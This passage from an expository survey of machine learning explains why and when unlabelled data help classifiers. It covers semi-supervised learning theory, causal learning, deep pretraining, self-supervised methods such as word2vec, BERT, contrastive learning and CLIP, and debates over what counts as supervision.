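For the first mailbox, θ consists of P(spam|prize) and P(spam|no prize), and μ is P(prize). A million more unlabelled emails would make the estimate of μ extremely accurate but would not change the estimates of θ, 0.72 and 0.16. A generative classifier's parameters are instead the share of emails that are spam, the frequency of "prize" in spam, and its frequency in other mail. P(prize) depends on all three, so unlabelled emails constrain them.

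This result follows mathematically from the assumption that the two priors are independent, so only that assumption is open to question. Seeger therefore concludes that a discriminative method can use unlabelled data only if its prior for θ depends on μ. One such prior is the cluster assumption, which holds that two items should have the same label if a path between them stays within regions where data are common. In the two-hump example, this favours a boundary near 0 over one through the middle of a hump. It gives no useful guidance for the uniform distribution, which has no gaps.

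Such assumptions matter more in semi-supervised learning than in ordinary supervised learning. Seeger points out that a supervised learner's prior assumptions hardly affect the result when there are enough labels, whereas an unsupervised learner's always do. A semi-supervised learner with ten labels and a million unlabelled items is much closer to the unsupervised case.

### How unlabelled data can do harm

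Fabio Cozman and Ira Cohen showed in 2002 that adding unlabelled data can make a generative classifier worse if its model of the data is wrong. For example, suppose half of all emails are ordinary and 100 words long, a quarter are spam of 400 words, and a quarter are spam of 800 words. The model gives each class a weight of one half, but wrongly assumes that the lengths in each class follow a single normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 words.

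With labelled emails, the fitted means are 100 words for ordinary mail and 600 for spam. The boundary is at 350 words, and every email is classified correctly even though the model is wrong. Without labels, maximum likelihood fits two groups to the lengths alone, and short spam is closer in length to ordinary mail than to long spam. The best fit has means of about 200 and 800 words and a boundary at 500, so all the short spam is classified as ordinary mail and the error is 25 percent. Even if EM starts from the correct means of 100 and 600, it gradually moves to this fit.

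When the learner has both kinds of data, the likelihood has one term for each email, labelled or not. A few labelled emails move the estimate towards the useful boundary, but a large number of unlabelled ones outweigh them. Cozman and colleagues (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models*, attribute the resulting loss of accuracy to bias, the part of the error that remains however much data one collects. They also show that unlabelled data can raise the error in situations where more labelled data would lower it. If the model is correct, the same parameters are best for both kinds of data, so this conflict doesn't arise.

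A weaker assumption, such as that the boundary lies where data are sparse, can fail too. *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál, 2008) gives simple examples. If two normal distributions with variance 1 have centres only 2 apart, the combined data have a single peak, and the best boundary runs through it. In another case, class A has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and class B has mean 4 and standard deviation 2. The best boundary is at about 1.7, but the data are sparsest between the classes at about 2.4, and putting the boundary there raises the error by about a quarter. In an extreme case with triangular distributions, the same method doubles the error. In all three cases each class has a single peak, which is the kind of data for which people recommend the method.

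### Stretching the line

Ben-David and colleagues also asked how much P(x) can help a learner who assumes nothing about how the labels relate to it. They let the learner know P(x) exactly, which is more than any amount of unlabelled data could provide, and counted the labels still needed in the worst case.

Their proof moves each point x to F(x), the share of the data below it. This stretches the number line where data are dense and compresses it where they are sparse, so the data end up spread uniformly between 0 and 1. A boundary that split the line into two parts still does so afterwards, so for this learner the two-humped distribution is exactly as hard as the uniform one. The valley at 0 moves to 1/2, and nothing distinguishes that point from any other unless one assumes that boundaries are more likely to lie in valleys.

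Suppose every item below some threshold is positive and every item above it is negative. A supervised learner can place the boundary at the highest positive item in the sample. This needs at most ln(1/δ)/ε labels to keep the error to at most ε with probability 1 − δ, or about 300 labels for an error of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. A learner given P(x) can instead place the boundary so that it splits the probability between the highest positive and lowest negative items in half. This needs at most (ln(1/δ) + ln 2)/(2ε) labels, or about 185 for the same error and confidence. The saving approaches a factor of two as δ gets smaller, and Ben-David and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. They find that the saving is similarly limited to a constant factor when labels are noisy and when the positive items fill several separate intervals.

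These proofs cover data on a line with a smooth density. The paper conjectures that something similar holds for every family of classifiers, but *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, 2013) proved that the advantage of knowing P(x) can become arbitrarily large as the VC dimension grows without limit, even without an assumption that links P(x) to the labels. The VC dimension measures the flexibility of a family of classifiers as the largest number of items that the family can label in every possible way.

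Worst-case results also have little bearing on data that do have clusters. In *Unlabeled Data*, Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008) identified large classes of problems in which semi-supervised learning does much better than supervised learning. It helps most when the gaps between clusters are wide enough to detect in the unlabelled data but too narrow to detect in the few labelled items. Ben-David and colleagues counter that even under a strong cluster assumption the saving is at most a factor of about d, the number of dimensions. That limit is severe for one-dimensional data, but a 28 by 28 pixel image has 784 dimensions, so it still allows large savings for images.

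### Causes and effects

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) proposed a rule in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* for judging whether a particular dataset will suit semi-supervised learning. Unlabelled data should help when the label causes the inputs, but not when the inputs cause the label.

Their main assumption is that causes arise independently of the mechanism that turns them into effects, so P(effect|cause) contains no information about P(cause). They also assume that no hidden third variable influences both cause and effect. Suppose x is a stretch of DNA and y is which pieces of it a cell cuts out when splicing. Here x causes y, so P(y|x) is the mechanism and is assumed to be unrelated to P(x). This is Seeger's independent prior with a physical justification. Collecting more unlabelled DNA sequences therefore shouldn't improve predictions of splicing.

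For handwritten digits, the direction is reversed. A person intends to write a 7, and that intention produces the image. The separate parts are now P(y), how often people write each digit, and P(x|y), how they write it. These two determine both P(x) and P(y|x), which therefore usually contain information about each other.

Unlabelled emails also help in the mailbox example if the sender's purpose causes the wording. When spam fell from 30 to 5 percent of the mail and its wording stayed the same, the share of emails containing "prize" fell from 25 to 12.5 percent. A learner who sees only the fall in "prize" can find the new spam share, s, by solving 0.125 = 0.6s + 0.1(1 − s), where 0.6 and 0.1 are the shares of spam and of other emails that contain the word. This gives s = 5 percent, so the learner can correct P(spam|prize) from 0.72 to 0.24 without any new labels.

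But the label in the mailbox records whether the owner marked an email as spam, which the owner did after reading it. So in one sense the email caused the label. The same is true of photographs annotated by paid workers. The argument still works if the recorded label closely matches an earlier cause of the email, such as the sender's purpose. But whether a dataset's labels count as causes or effects of its inputs can be a matter of judgement.

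Schölkopf and colleagues state that they prove no theorems. Their evidence is a reanalysis of three earlier studies, with the datasets sorted by causal direction. Among eight benchmark datasets, semi-supervised methods helped on most of those where the label caused the data or shared a hidden cause with them, but gave no significant gain on the only one where the data caused the label. Among 26 further datasets, self-training, in which a classifier learns from its own guessed labels, helped on several of the first kind and on none of the three where the data caused the label.

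A third study covered 31 regression problems, with the categories fixed before the analysis. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven problems in which the target caused the inputs (p = 0.0156, the smallest value this test can produce with seven datasets). They had no clear effect on the nine problems in which the inputs caused the target (p = 0.65). The hypothesis that unlabelled data do not help in this second case has weaker support, because a test on nine datasets could easily miss a modest benefit.

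Later work supplied some of the missing theory. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), a review, describes a measure of dependence that must be positive in the opposite direction if it is zero in the causal direction. The review also notes that some older guarantees fit the pattern. Co-training, for example, uses two separate sets of features, such as the words on a web page and the words in links to it. Its guarantee requires the two sets to be independent once the label is known, as one would expect if the label causes both. According to *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), studies of natural language processing have found similar results.

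In many problems, some inputs help cause the label and others are effects of it. A doctor, for example, may diagnose a disease from both risk factors and symptoms. For such cases, von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption*, recommend using the distribution of the symptoms given the risk factors, rather than the distribution of all the inputs together. If the symptoms of smokers of the same age fall into two clusters, the clusters may well correspond to the sick and the healthy. Clusters in the risk factors alone, such as smokers and non-smokers, do not provide this information.

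### Pretraining deep networks, 2006 to 2012

For a few years, unlabelled data seemed to be the key to training deep neural networks, which pass an item through many layers of adjustable units. Networks with more than two or three layers often gave poor results when trained from random starting values. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh got around this by training one layer at a time without labels. The first layer, a simplified Boltzmann machine, learned to model P(x). Its outputs became the data for the second layer, and so on. They used labels only at the end, to adjust the whole network. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues soon got similar results with autoencoders, networks that compress an item and then try to reconstruct it.

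In 2010, Dumitru Erhan, Bengio and colleagues investigated why pretraining worked. One possibility was that it merely left the weights at a convenient size. To test this, they drew new weights at random with the same spread of values as in a pretrained network. For a network with two hidden layers classifying handwritten digits, the error was about 1.8 percent from an ordinary random start, 1.7 percent with the matched values and 1.4 percent with pretraining. The size of the weights therefore explained only a small part of the gain.

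Pretrained networks often fitted the training labels no better than other networks, or even worse, and still made fewer errors on new data. This counts against the explanation that pretraining helps by making the labels easier to fit. With very small layers, pretraining made results worse. Both findings suggest that pretraining restricts the network, keeping it close to features that describe the data well. This restriction is a prior of the kind Seeger called for, in which the solution for P(y|x) depends on P(x).

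Most restrictions of this kind matter less as labelled data accumulate. But when Erhan and colleagues trained on a practically endless supply of artificially distorted digits, the advantage of pretraining persisted. They suggested that the starting point and the earliest examples lead the network into a region it can't easily leave.

Other techniques soon showed that unsupervised pretraining could be unnecessary. In 2011 Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio found that deep networks could train well without it if they used rectified units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won the ImageNet competition with a network of such units trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs. The correct category was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the pictures, against 26.2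 percent for the runner-up. The three researchers left out unsupervised pretraining to keep the experiments simple, although they still expected it to help.

Layer-by-layer pretraining then largely disappeared from image recognition. The networks of 2012 had far more labels and better units, and either change would have reduced the need for pretraining, so its decline doesn't show that P(x) had been useless. Learning from unlabelled data before training on labels stayed attractive where labels were scarce compared with raw data, and from 2018 it returned on a much larger scale in the generative pretraining of language models.

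### Adding the labels last

Pretraining still ends with a stage that uses labels to adjust the network. In *Is Supervised Learning Really That Different From Unsupervised?*, Allerbo and Schön (2026) removed that stage by fixing every parameter of a supervised model without looking at the labels. They used the labels only afterwards, to make predictions.

This is possible because many models predict with a weighted sum of the training labels:

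prediction = s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + sₙyₙ.

The simplest example is the k-nearest-neighbour method. To predict whether a new email is spam with k = 3, one averages the labels of the three most similar training emails. If these are 1, 0 and 1, the prediction is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3. Each of the three neighbours has a weight of 1/3, and every other email has a weight of 0. These weights depend only on x, because x determines which emails are similar. But people normally choose k by checking predictions against known labels.

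Allerbo and Schön instead choose such settings so that predictions for new items vary about as much as the training labels do. A model that smooths too heavily gives nearly the same prediction everywhere, while the predictions of one that smooths too little may vary wildly in the gaps between training items. With the labels centred on zero, the comparison is between the average of y² over the training items and the average squared prediction over new items.

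This comparison still includes the labels, so the next step is to replace them with uncorrelated random numbers that have mean 0 and the same variance. The squared prediction then averages that variance times s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ². The two sides match if this sum of squared weights averages 1 over new items, which doesn't depend on the labels. In their main experiments, Allerbo and Schön use a stricter version that compares whole matrices of weights, and so also penalises models in which a few training items dominate.

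The method evaluates the weights on new items, which it samples from a normal distribution with the same means and correlations as the training items. This distribution is a crude model of P(x), and it helps to select the model of P(y|x).

In ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, the rule sets the strength of the penalty to 0.12 when there are as many features as training items and both numbers are large. The best value is 1 divided by the ratio of signal to noise, so 0.12 is right only if the signal is about eight times as strong as the noise, which one can't know without labels. Allerbo and Schön prove that for ratios between 1 and 80 the expected squared error stays below 2.45 times the best achievable, but the error can be far worse when the ratio is outside a suitable range.

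Neural networks and random forests took more work, because training normally uses labels throughout. Allerbo and Schön trained both on random labels. For the networks, they tracked how much each training label contributed to each prediction, then replaced the random labels with the true ones. Earlier experiments, which never made this replacement, had found that networks trained on random labels classify new items no better than chance.

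The experiments used two sets of images, handwritten digits and small photographs, and four regression problems. Each experiment had ten runs, with 500 training items and 100 test items per run. The table gives the median score for ordinary training first, then the median for training without labels. For the images, the score is accuracy, where chance is 0.10. For the regression problems, it is the share of variance explained, where always predicting the average scores 0.

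| Model | Digits | Photographs | Steel plant energy | Computer run time | Superconductors | City power use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ridge regression | – | – | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| Kernel ridge regression (a curved version) | – | – | 1.00 / 0.95 | 0.91 / 0.65 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.79 / 0.75 |
| Neural network | 0.82 / 0.75 | 0.32 / 0.33 | 0.95 / 0.98 | 0.69 / 0.71 | 0.67 / 0.72 | 0.69 / 0.68 |
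| Nearest neighbours | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.23 / 0.25 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.73 / 0.74 |
| Random forest | 0.83 / 0.29 | 0.33 / 0.21 | 0.99 / 0.82 | 0.96 / 0.34 | 0.80 / 0.51 | 0.77 / 0.52 |

Excluding random forests, 18 of the 20 pairs differ by at most 0.05. As a control, Allerbo and Schön removed the labels from a standard selection method, generalised cross-validation. Without labels, this method always chose the smoothest possible model and performed at chance level, as their theory predicts, so the good scores depend on their particular rule.

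Labels do matter when training the forests. A forest is a set of decision trees, each sorting items by a series of questions about their features, such as whether a certain pixel is dark. Training normally picks questions that separate items with different labels. When the labels are random, the questions are arbitrary, and accuracy on the digits falls from 0.83 to 0.29.

Comparing each model with its own label-free version also understates how much labels help, because in practice people use them to choose between models too. On the computer run times, the forest is the best model with labels, at 0.96, and nearest neighbours is the best without them, at 0.83.

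Allerbo and Schön aim to show that supervised and unsupervised learning are closely related. They don't recommend training without labels, and they have no evidence that their selection rule is the best. For neural networks, calculating the weights takes so much computation that they used only 500 training items and a single hidden layer. Every item that one later wants to classify must also be present during training, so it is unclear whether the result extends to deep networks, whose success is often credited to features learned with the help of labels.

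The method doesn't reduce the number of labels needed either. In the two-hump example, knowing P(x) reduces that number to one or three. With this method, each prediction is still a weighted sum of the training labels, and all 500 must be available before the model makes its first prediction.

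## Self-supervised learning: taking the labels from the data, 1990s to 2026

Self-supervised learning takes its labels from the data. A program can hide one part of an item, such as a word in a sentence, and learn to predict it from the rest. The learning algorithm receives pairs of inputs and targets, as in ordinary supervised learning, but as in unsupervised learning, nobody has to annotate the data.

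### Sight and sound as each other's labels

Virginia de Sa's *Learning Classification with Unlabeled Data* (1994) replaced labels with signals that occur together, such as the sight of a cow and the sound of its moo. One network classifies images and another classifies sounds. Training uses each network's output as the label for the other and moves their decision boundaries to reduce the number of disagreements.

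These labels are often wrong, but the errors can cancel. Suppose the image network misclassifies a share a of the items in class A and a share b of those in class B, regardless of how the items sound. The sound network then finds its best boundary where

(1 − 2a) · P(A) · P(x|A) = (1 − 2b) · P(B) · P(x|B).

The boundary is correct whenever a and b are equal and below one half, because the two factors cancel. Perfect labels are the case where both are zero. Unequal errors may also move the boundary only slightly. In the two-hump example, if the other network mislabels 20 percent of class A and none of class B, the boundary moves from 0 to −0.13.

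Two networks that always output "cow" never disagree, so the global minimum of disagreement is useless for classification. The algorithm has to settle in a local minimum where the networks still distinguish the classes.

For the test, de Sa used recordings of ten vowels by 75 speakers, each described by two resonance frequencies, and gave the two networks recordings of the same vowel. The networks classified 76 percent correctly. When de Sa instead matched the vowels at random, for example pairing every [a] with an [i], accuracy rose to 79 percent, because vowels that one network confused were then often easy for the other. A related supervised method reached 80 percent. Clustering without labels and then naming the clusters in the best possible way reached 72 percent. All the self-supervised scores are for the training data. De Sa also needed the vowel labels to pair the recordings, whereas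 the sight and sound of a real cow occur together without labels.

This method finds boundaries between classes and estimates no distribution. Someone still has to name the classes.

### Neighbouring words

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, which represents each word by a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers. In its best-known version, the program takes pairs of words that occur close together in text, adds pairs in which the second word is random, and trains a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. The classifier's score for a pair is the dot product of the two words' vectors, so words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

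As with noise-contrastive estimation, the classifier's odds give a ratio of probabilities. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that, with long enough vectors and one random pair for each real one, the best score is

log [P(word, neighbour) / (P(word) · P(neighbour))].

If "prize" makes up one word in 1,000 overall but one in 50 near "won", the ratio is 20 and the score is 3.0. The ratio would still be 20 if "prize" were ten times rarer both overall and near "won". So the score measures how strongly two words are associated, but we can't tell from it how common either word is.

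### Rotated photographs and missing patches

Images have no words to hide, so researchers invented other tasks. Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, rotated photographs by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained a network to recognise which rotation they had applied. Researchers call this a pretext task because nobody needs the answer. It is meant to make the network learn features that also help with other tasks, such as recognising objects. Hernandez-Garcia (2020) lists further examples in *Rethinking supervised learning*, including colouring grey pictures and solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs.

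A rotation network estimates P(rotation|image). If all four rotations are equally common, Bayes' rule turns this into a comparison between four versions of one picture:

P(90°|image) = P(image turned back by 90°) / Σ P(image turned back by r),

where the sum runs over the four rotations r, and P on the right-hand side is the distribution of photographs as people take them. If an upright lighthouse is 97 times as common in photographs as each of its three rotated versions, the best network is 97 percent sure of the answer. For a round plate seen from above, it can only give each rotation 25 percent. The network therefore learns something about P(x), but only how the four versions of a picture compare. It learns nothing about whether lighthouses are more common than plates. It also depends on people's habit of holding their cameras level.

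Hiding patches of an image is closer to hiding words. The masked autoencoder, which Kaiming He and colleagues introduced in late 2021, hides almost three-quarters of each image and learns to reconstruct it (Quanta Magazine, 2022). The usual loss is the squared error on the hidden pixels, which is minimised by predicting the average of each pixel's possible values. Suppose a hidden pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). Predicting either colour gives an expected squared error of 0.5, while predicting grey (0.5) gives 0.25. So the network learns to predict grey, even though the pixel is never grey. Yann LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, explains the blurry output of video predictors in the same way.

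A language model avoids this problem by giving a probability to every word in its vocabulary. In Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), LeCun and Ishan Misra point out that one cannot list all possible images, and doubt that anyone will find a suitable way to represent distributions over them. The masked autoencoder's success later that year suggests that pretraining can work well without such a representation. In *Self-Supervised Learning From Images With a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), Assran, Duval and colleagues take another approach, predicting a vector of features for the hidden part of an image instead of its pixels.

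### Masked words and conflicting conditionals

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learns by filling gaps in text. Training selects 15 percent of the tokens, hides most of them, and minimises the average of −log P(hidden token|the rest of the text). BERT thus learns a separate conditional distribution for every pattern of gaps, and training does not force these distributions to agree.

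The mailbox shows how they can conflict. Treat each email as a text of two tokens, one for whether it contains "prize" and one for whether it is spam. A masked model can hide either token and predict it from the other. Suppose it has learned these probabilities:

| Hidden token | Probabilities |
|---|---|
| Spam or not | P(spam\|prize) = 0.72 and P(spam\|no prize) = 0.16 |
| "Prize" or not | P(prize\|spam) = 0.6 and P(prize\|not spam) = 0.3 |

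For every 18 spam emails with "prize", the 0.72 implies 7 non-spam emails with the word. The 0.6 implies 12 spam emails without it, and the 0.16 then implies 63 non-spam emails without it. So 7 of the 70 non-spam emails contain "prize", and the last probability has to be 0.1. With 0.3, each row of the table is still a valid conditional distribution, but no mailbox could match both rows.

Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, explain the problem by counting. A joint distribution over texts of L tokens, from a vocabulary of V, has V^L − 1 free numbers. The conditional distributions for texts with a single gap have L · (V^L − V^(L−1)). In the mailbox example, the joint distribution has three free numbers and the conditionals have four. For a text of ten tokens, the conditionals have about ten times as many as the joint distribution. A model that only predicts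 the next token has exactly as many as the joint distribution, so it can't contradict itself in this way.

To measure the conflicts, Young and colleagues collected 7,431 sets of four word pairs, such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs", that fit the same place in a sentence. Eight conditional probabilities connect the four pairs, and any seven of them determine the eighth. In RoBERTa, a better-trained version of BERT, the probability calculated from the other seven typically differed from the model's own by a factor of more than two. They also asked a larger masked model, UL2, multiple-choice exam questions with different patterns of gaps. Two patterns led to different answers 14 percent of the time on average. Taking the most confident answer from several patterns often improved accuracy.

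The probability a model assigns to a text can also depend on the order in which it fills the gaps. In a toy case from *CONTESTS* (2024), the same two-word sentence has a probability of 0.81 in one order and 0.01 in the other. When BERT fills two gaps at once, it treats them as independent, so after "we flew to" it may combine "New" from "New York" with "Angeles" from "Los Angeles".

Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023), in *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, searched for the joint distribution over two gaps whose conditionals come closest to BERT's. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among. For neighbouring words in one set of sentences, perplexity fell from 75 when the gaps were treated as independent to 22 with the joint distribution. The joint distribution's conditionals also predicted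 single words slightly better than BERT's on these sentences (13.3 against 13.8), but slightly worse on a set of news summaries. The method requires running BERT more than 28,000 times for each example and handles only two gaps, so it isn't practical for whole texts.

Real text has a joint distribution, so a masked model's conditionals would not conflict if it had learned them all perfectly. The conflicts come from errors in the individual conditionals. They matter little for using BERT's features in another task, but they matter for generating text or estimating how probable a sentence is.

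### Contrastive learning and the choice of views

Contrastive learning, which became popular for images around 2020, predicts neither pixels nor words. The program makes two altered copies, or views, of each photograph by cropping it, flipping it or changing its colours. A network turns each view into a vector, and the similarity of two vectors gives a score s. For a view x, the network must pick out its partner x⁺, the other view of the same photograph, from among views of other photographs. The usual loss, which Aaron van den Oord, Yazhe Li and Oriol Vinyals introduced in 2018, is

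loss = −log [exp(s(x, x⁺)) / Σ exp(s(x, x′))],

where the sum runs over all the candidates x′, including the partner. This is the cross-entropy loss of a classifier that has as many classes as there are candidates.

The best scores follow from Bayes' rule. The true partner comes from P(x′|x), and every other candidate comes from P(x′). The probability that a particular candidate is the partner is therefore proportional to

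P(x′|x) / P(x′) = P(x, x′) / (P(x) · P(x′)).

If this ratio is 20 for one candidate, 1 for another and 0.5 for a third, the probability that the first is the partner is 20/21.5, or 93 percent. At the optimum, exp(s) equals this ratio up to a factor that is the same for all the candidates. Contrastive learning estimates the same kind of density ratio as word2vec. It never estimates P(x), so the network can't generate a photograph, and its score doesn't measure how common a photograph is.

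P(x, x′) doesn't exist until someone decides how to make the views. If the program changes colours at random, a red bird and the same bird in blue become a common pair, and the network learns to ignore colour. This is useful for telling birds from cars but harmful for telling apart two species that differ only in colour. Lao (2026) points out in *Position: Unlabeled ≠ No Human Supervision in Visual Learning* that flipping a road sign can reverse its meaning. The method also assumes that two views of a photograph show the same thing and that different photographs show different things. This is reasonable for a picture of one dog, but two crops of a street scene may show a bicycle and a shop window, and a microscope slide may have no main object.

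The other photographs prevent the failure that de Sa had to avoid, in which a network produces the same output for every input. Meta AI calls this collapse and complains that covering all the ways in which pictures can differ takes a very large number of contrasting images. Some later methods do without contrasting images, for example by making the networks for the two views slightly different. The derivation above does not apply to these methods, and their scores have no simple meaning as probabilities.

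### Captions as labels

In 2021 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI applied the contrastive loss to images and their captions, training a model called CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One network turns each image into a vector, another does the same for each text, and the two are trained together to match each image with its own text. To classify a new image, one writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the caption whose vector is most similar to the image's.

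Here x is the image and y the text, and the ratio P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)) equals P(x|y) / P(x). For a given image, P(x) is the same for every caption, so CLIP gives the highest score to the caption with the highest P(x|y), although it can't calculate P(x|y) itself. A generative classifier follows the same rule if all its labels are equally common, so the rule can go wrong when some labels are much rarer than others.

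People wrote the captions to inform readers or sell things, not to train a classifier. Radford and colleagues use the term "natural language supervision" in their title, but whether CLIP is supervised depends on what counts as the item. The caption is an outside label if the item is the image, but if the item is the web page, CLIP predicts one part of it from another and is self-supervised, like a network that matches cows with their sounds.

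### From "unsupervised" to "self-supervised"

De Sa used the term in the 1990s, including in the title of a companion paper, *Minimizing Disagreement for Self-Supervised Classification*. LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, made it popular much later. In the abstract of the December 2016 NeurIPS keynote *Predictive Learning*, LeCun promised a general formulation of "unsupervised learning", and Hernandez-Garcia quotes a slide that equates the two terms. In the same talk, LeCun compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the bulk, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. LeCun showed the cake again in February 2019 with "self-supervised" in place of "unsupervised", as Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) reported. LeCun wrote on social media that the reason for the change was that "unsupervised" is "both a loaded and confusing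 term".

According to Meta AI's article, "unsupervised" suggests that the learner gets no feedback, whereas a self-supervised learner gets far more than a supervised one. In slides from a talk, LeCun (2022) estimates the feedback at a few bits for some of the samples in reinforcement learning, 10 to 10,000 bits per sample in supervised learning, and millions of bits per sample in self-supervised learning on video. These figures measure the size of the target, not how much of it is worth learning. Most of the bits in a video frame describe details such as the exact texture of leaves, which nobody can predict and few tasks require.

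### Is all learning supervised?

One objection to the new name is that if self-supervised learning has targets and a loss for missing them, it is simply supervised learning. Odaibo (2019), in *Is 'Unsupervised Learning' a Misconceived Term?*, extends this objection to unsupervised learning in general. Odaibo treats an item's position as its label in k-means, with its distance from the centres as the loss, and the image to be reconstructed as the label in an autoencoder. Odaibo would replace the old terms with "internally" and "externally" supervised, which mostly keeps the existing division. The main exception is the generative adversarial network, which Odaibo counts as externally supervised because its designer labels the images as real or synthetic, although these labels need no annotator.

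Hernandez-Garcia regards "unsupervised", "semi-supervised" and "self-supervised" mostly as brand names, and argues that one can formalise all self-supervised tasks as supervised learning. Another argument uses the no-free-lunch theorem, by which all methods classify unseen items equally well on average over all possible problems. A learner therefore needs prior knowledge about the problem to succeed, and Hernandez-Garcia counts that knowledge as supervision.

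Negrinho (2020), in *The illusion of unsupervised learning*, defines supervision most broadly, as anything that steers a model, including the existence of the data. Clustering, for example, depends on how an expert chose to describe the items. Emails described by length will form different groups from emails described by sender, so the expert's choice affects the result much as an annotator's decisions would.

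The point about form is correct, as the chain rule already showed for text. The broader claim makes the word "supervision" useless, because if every choice is supervision, we need another word for what annotators do. Outside labels also differ mathematically from the other choices. A self-supervised learner that sees only whether emails contain "prize" must learn the same model for the two mailboxes with the same P(x). It would need an annotator's labels to find how the mailboxes differ, because no target taken from the emails could reveal it.

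There are also practical differences. McAllester observes that with massive data one usually models distributions so broad that any single guess is almost certain to be wrong. A network isn't expected to guess the exact colours of a photograph, but a spam filter should usually be right. Schmarje, Santarossa and colleagues (2020) also distinguish the terms in *A Survey on Semi-, Self- and Unsupervised Learning in Image Classification*. They class k-means as unsupervised but not self-supervised, because it doesn't generate labels to learn from. They consider a network that learns first from a pretext task and then from labelled images to be neither, because it uses outside labels. They therefore sort methods by the stage of training at which labels enter, which is less ambiguous than any of the names.

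### Curation as supervision

Lao agrees with the critics that people influence learning even when they provide no labels, but keeps the usual definition of unsupervised learning. In a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Lao asks researchers to disclose these influences.

Many human choices enter with the data. ImageNet's collectors chose its pictures to fit a list of categories from a dictionary-like database. Photographers put the object they care about in the middle. An image search for "cup" returns mostly cups with their handles on the right. People had also decided what to photograph and post before Meta AI trained one of its networks on a billion Instagram pictures that it describes as random and uncurated.

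As evidence that this matters, Lao compares networks of the DINO family, which learn from different views of unlabelled images. The test freezes each network and trains a linear classifier on its features with ImageNet's labels. Accuracy rises with the amount of training data as long as the pictures centre on objects, but drops when the larger collection consists of more generic images. Lao concludes that the training objective relies on how people frame their pictures. This is plausible given the assumptions behind the choice of views, but the test can't establish it, because ImageNet's pictures are also centred on objects. Training on similar pictures would therefore help even if the objective didn't rely on framing.

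Lao also counted the words in paper titles at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. The share of titles with "unsupervised" peaked at nearly 4 percent in 2021 and fell to about 1 percent by 2025. "Self-supervised" declined as well, so the newer name didn't simply replace the older one. When a language model scanned the full texts of all 17,435 CVPR papers from 2015 to 2025, the pattern was the same. The share of such work rose from 10 percent in 2015 to 22 percent in 2021, then fell to 13 percent in 2025.

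From 2020 to 2025, 287 CVPR papers had "unsupervised" in the title. Lao's team checked them by hand and found that a growing share rely on a model that someone else pretrained. A few families of models, including DINO and CLIP, account for much of this reliance. An "unsupervised" method built on CLIP depends on 400 million captions that people wrote. It may also appear to discover objects by itself when the pretrained model could already recognise them.

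Lao offers three possible reasons for the decline in the use of the words: methods with weaker assumptions compare badly with those that use large pretrained models, authors now treat pretraining as routine, and users don't care how a model was trained. The counts can't show which is right.

The proposed remedy is a short checklist. Authors would state

- which pretrained models they use and roughly how much computation went into them;
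- whether they keep those models fixed or train them further;
- what data the models learned from, and how much these overlap with the task;
- how someone collected and filtered the data;
- which alterations of an image the method treats as irrelevant;
- whether anyone used the test data to adjust the pretrained model.

Lao also wants authors to try their methods with several kinds of pretrained model, since a method that works with only one may owe its success to that model.

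The paper answers four objections. The first is that human choices are unavoidable, so the distinction is only semantic. Lao replies that unavoidable assumptions are even more worth stating. The second is that it is sensible to exploit the way people take photographs. Lao agrees, but wants authors to say when they do so. The third is that only performance matters. Lao replies that good results may not carry over to other kinds of images, and that knowing the assumptions helps predict when they will. The fourth is that more attention to assumptions would fragment the field. Lao expects the opposite, because researchers could then judge methods with weak assumptions on their own terms, but the paper gives no evidence for this.

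## Language-model pretraining, 2018 to 2026

The models behind today's chatbots are first trained by generative pretraining, in which a network learns from a very large collection of documents to give a high probability to each next token. OpenAI's early papers called this unsupervised learning because nobody annotates the documents. But as in supervised learning, each prediction has a known answer, which is the token that comes next in the document.

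### One loss, two descriptions

Suppose the documents include an English–French word list with the line "cheese = fromage", and each of the line's three parts is one token. The model gives each token a probability based on everything before it. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of that probability, measured in bits if the logarithm has base 2.

| Token | Probability | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
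| cheese | 0.01 | 6.644 |
| = | 0.5 | 1.000 |
| fromage | 0.8 | 0.322 |
| Whole line | 0.004 | 7.966 |

By the chain rule, the product of the three predictions is the model's probability for the whole line. The same multiplication gives a probability for any text, so the language model is a model of P(x). It generates text by drawing a first token, then a second given the first, and so on.

Each prediction is also a classification problem whose classes are the tokens in the vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 classes, and a document of 1,000 tokens provides about 1,000 training examples.

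Some conditional distributions are easier than others to obtain from a model that reads left to right. The model directly outputs the probability of "fromage" after "cheese =". Finding the probability that a line ending in "= fromage" began with "cheese" requires computing the probability of the line with every possible first word and applying Bayes' rule.

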